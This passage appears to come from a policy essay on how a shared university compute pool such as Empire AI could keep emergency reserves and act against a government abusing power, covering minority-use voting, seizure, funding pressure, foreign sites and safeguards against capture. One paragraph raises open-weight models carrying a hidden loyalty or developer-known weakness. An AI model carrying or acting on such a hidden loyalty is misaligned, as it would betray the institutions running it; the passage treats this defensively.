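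The pool could reduce the damage by matching its response to its confidence that an alarm is real. After an unconfirmed alarm, it might only copy model weights and usage records to other sites, which takes few resources and is easy to reverse. It would cancel members' ordinary jobs only after the panel confirmed the trigger.

### A reserve that a minority can use

A standing reserve would save the time needed to find machines. Reserving a tenth of Empire AI's supply would take up 630,000 service units a year, almost one university's whole allocation. The pool would lose much less if it let preemptible jobs run on those machines until an emergency. The reserve could process the million leaked pages in about six hours under the assumptions above.

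Public authorities decide when to use the machines in an emergency, both in the proposed American reserve and under EuroHPC's emergency clause. That arrangement suits a flood or an epidemic, but if the authority that holds the emergency powers is abusing its power, members need a way to act without its permission.

Members may also need to act without a majority. Voting rules designed to stop a large member from dominating ordinary business can let frightened or bribed members block an emergency response. A pool of ten could let any three members use their own shares of the reserve together for thirty days. The table shows how often enough members would act, assuming they decide independently.

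| Members needed | Real abuse, each member acts with 30% probability | No abuse, each member acts by mistake with 10% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three of ten | 62% | 7% |
| Six of ten | 5% | Under 0.1% |

Lowering the threshold makes a real response about 13 times as likely, but it also produces many more false ones. In practice, members would read the same news and talk to one another, so their mistakes would tend to coincide and the rate of false responses could exceed 7%.

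The main objection is that a government retaliating against the three members could close the whole cluster, and the other seven would lose access because of a decision they had opposed. Separate sites would limit that harm, but a consortium like Empire AI, with all its machines in Buffalo, cannot offer them yet. Members could at least vote on whether to accept this risk before joining.

### Seizure, funding cuts and machines abroad

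A government that can seize a pool's machines doesn't need to persuade the pool. Courts may eventually rule against the seizure, but often too late. President Truman seized most of the American steel industry on April 8, 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him on June 2. The owners won completely, but even in a working legal system that took eight weeks. A group that had already taken power might ignore the court or replace its judges.

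The government could put pressure on a pool by cutting funds, without seizing it. Running the equivalent of 720 H100s for ninety days would cost about $780,000 at the rate Columbia lists for a service unit, which a donor could cover. But members also depend on the government for research grants, student aid and visas. Columbia, one of Empire AI's universities, lost roughly $400 million in 2025, about 500 times the cost of those ninety days. An emergency fund for the pool would therefore protect its electricity supply but would not shield its members from that pressure.

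Sites under several governments offer better protection. If a pool keeps copies of its software, weights and data in three countries, no single government can seize them all, and members in the other two can continue when one site goes offline. EuroHPC already has machines in several countries. Volunteers could add more machines, although their home connections and varied hardware suit small models better than large ones.

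Foreign sites have their own problems. The accused government could call their help foreign interference, and many of its citizens might agree. Privacy and export laws may forbid the data transfers that an investigation needs. A government can also cut international internet links, so that people can't reach machines that are still running. Since most of the sites would use American chips, a hostile American government could stop them from expanding or replacing equipment, though it could not quickly disable what they already had.

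### If the pool is the danger

A pool strong enough to resist a seizure of power could also assist one. A faction might declare a lawful government illegitimate and use the pool's reserve against it, or use the reserve to flood an election with propaganda. Searching for software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Large pools would be the most tempting to capture, and their emergency procedures would bypass many of the committees that normally slow such a plan.

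A developer could also publish open weights for a model that has a hidden loyalty or a weakness only the developer knows how to exploit. If every member ran that model, the whole pool would have the same flaw. Running models from several developers and comparing their answers would help, but it would use more GPU-hours and slow the work.

Members could restrict emergency use to a short list of tasks, such as repairing software for institutions that ask for help, searching documents, and publishing sourced information. They could forbid attacks on other people's systems and make every emergency grant expire unless a majority renewed it. An outside auditor, preferably based in a country the accused government does not control, could check the logs. Publishing the logs in full would expose sources and tell attackers which flaws remained, so the public would have to trust the auditor for a while.

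These safeguards also take time. If two people must approve each task and an auditor must be able to see it, the pool needs staff on call at night and a way to reach them when phones or networks fail. A pool could test this in an afternoon by inventing an incident, asking members to decide whether the trigger applies, and timing how long the first job takes to start.
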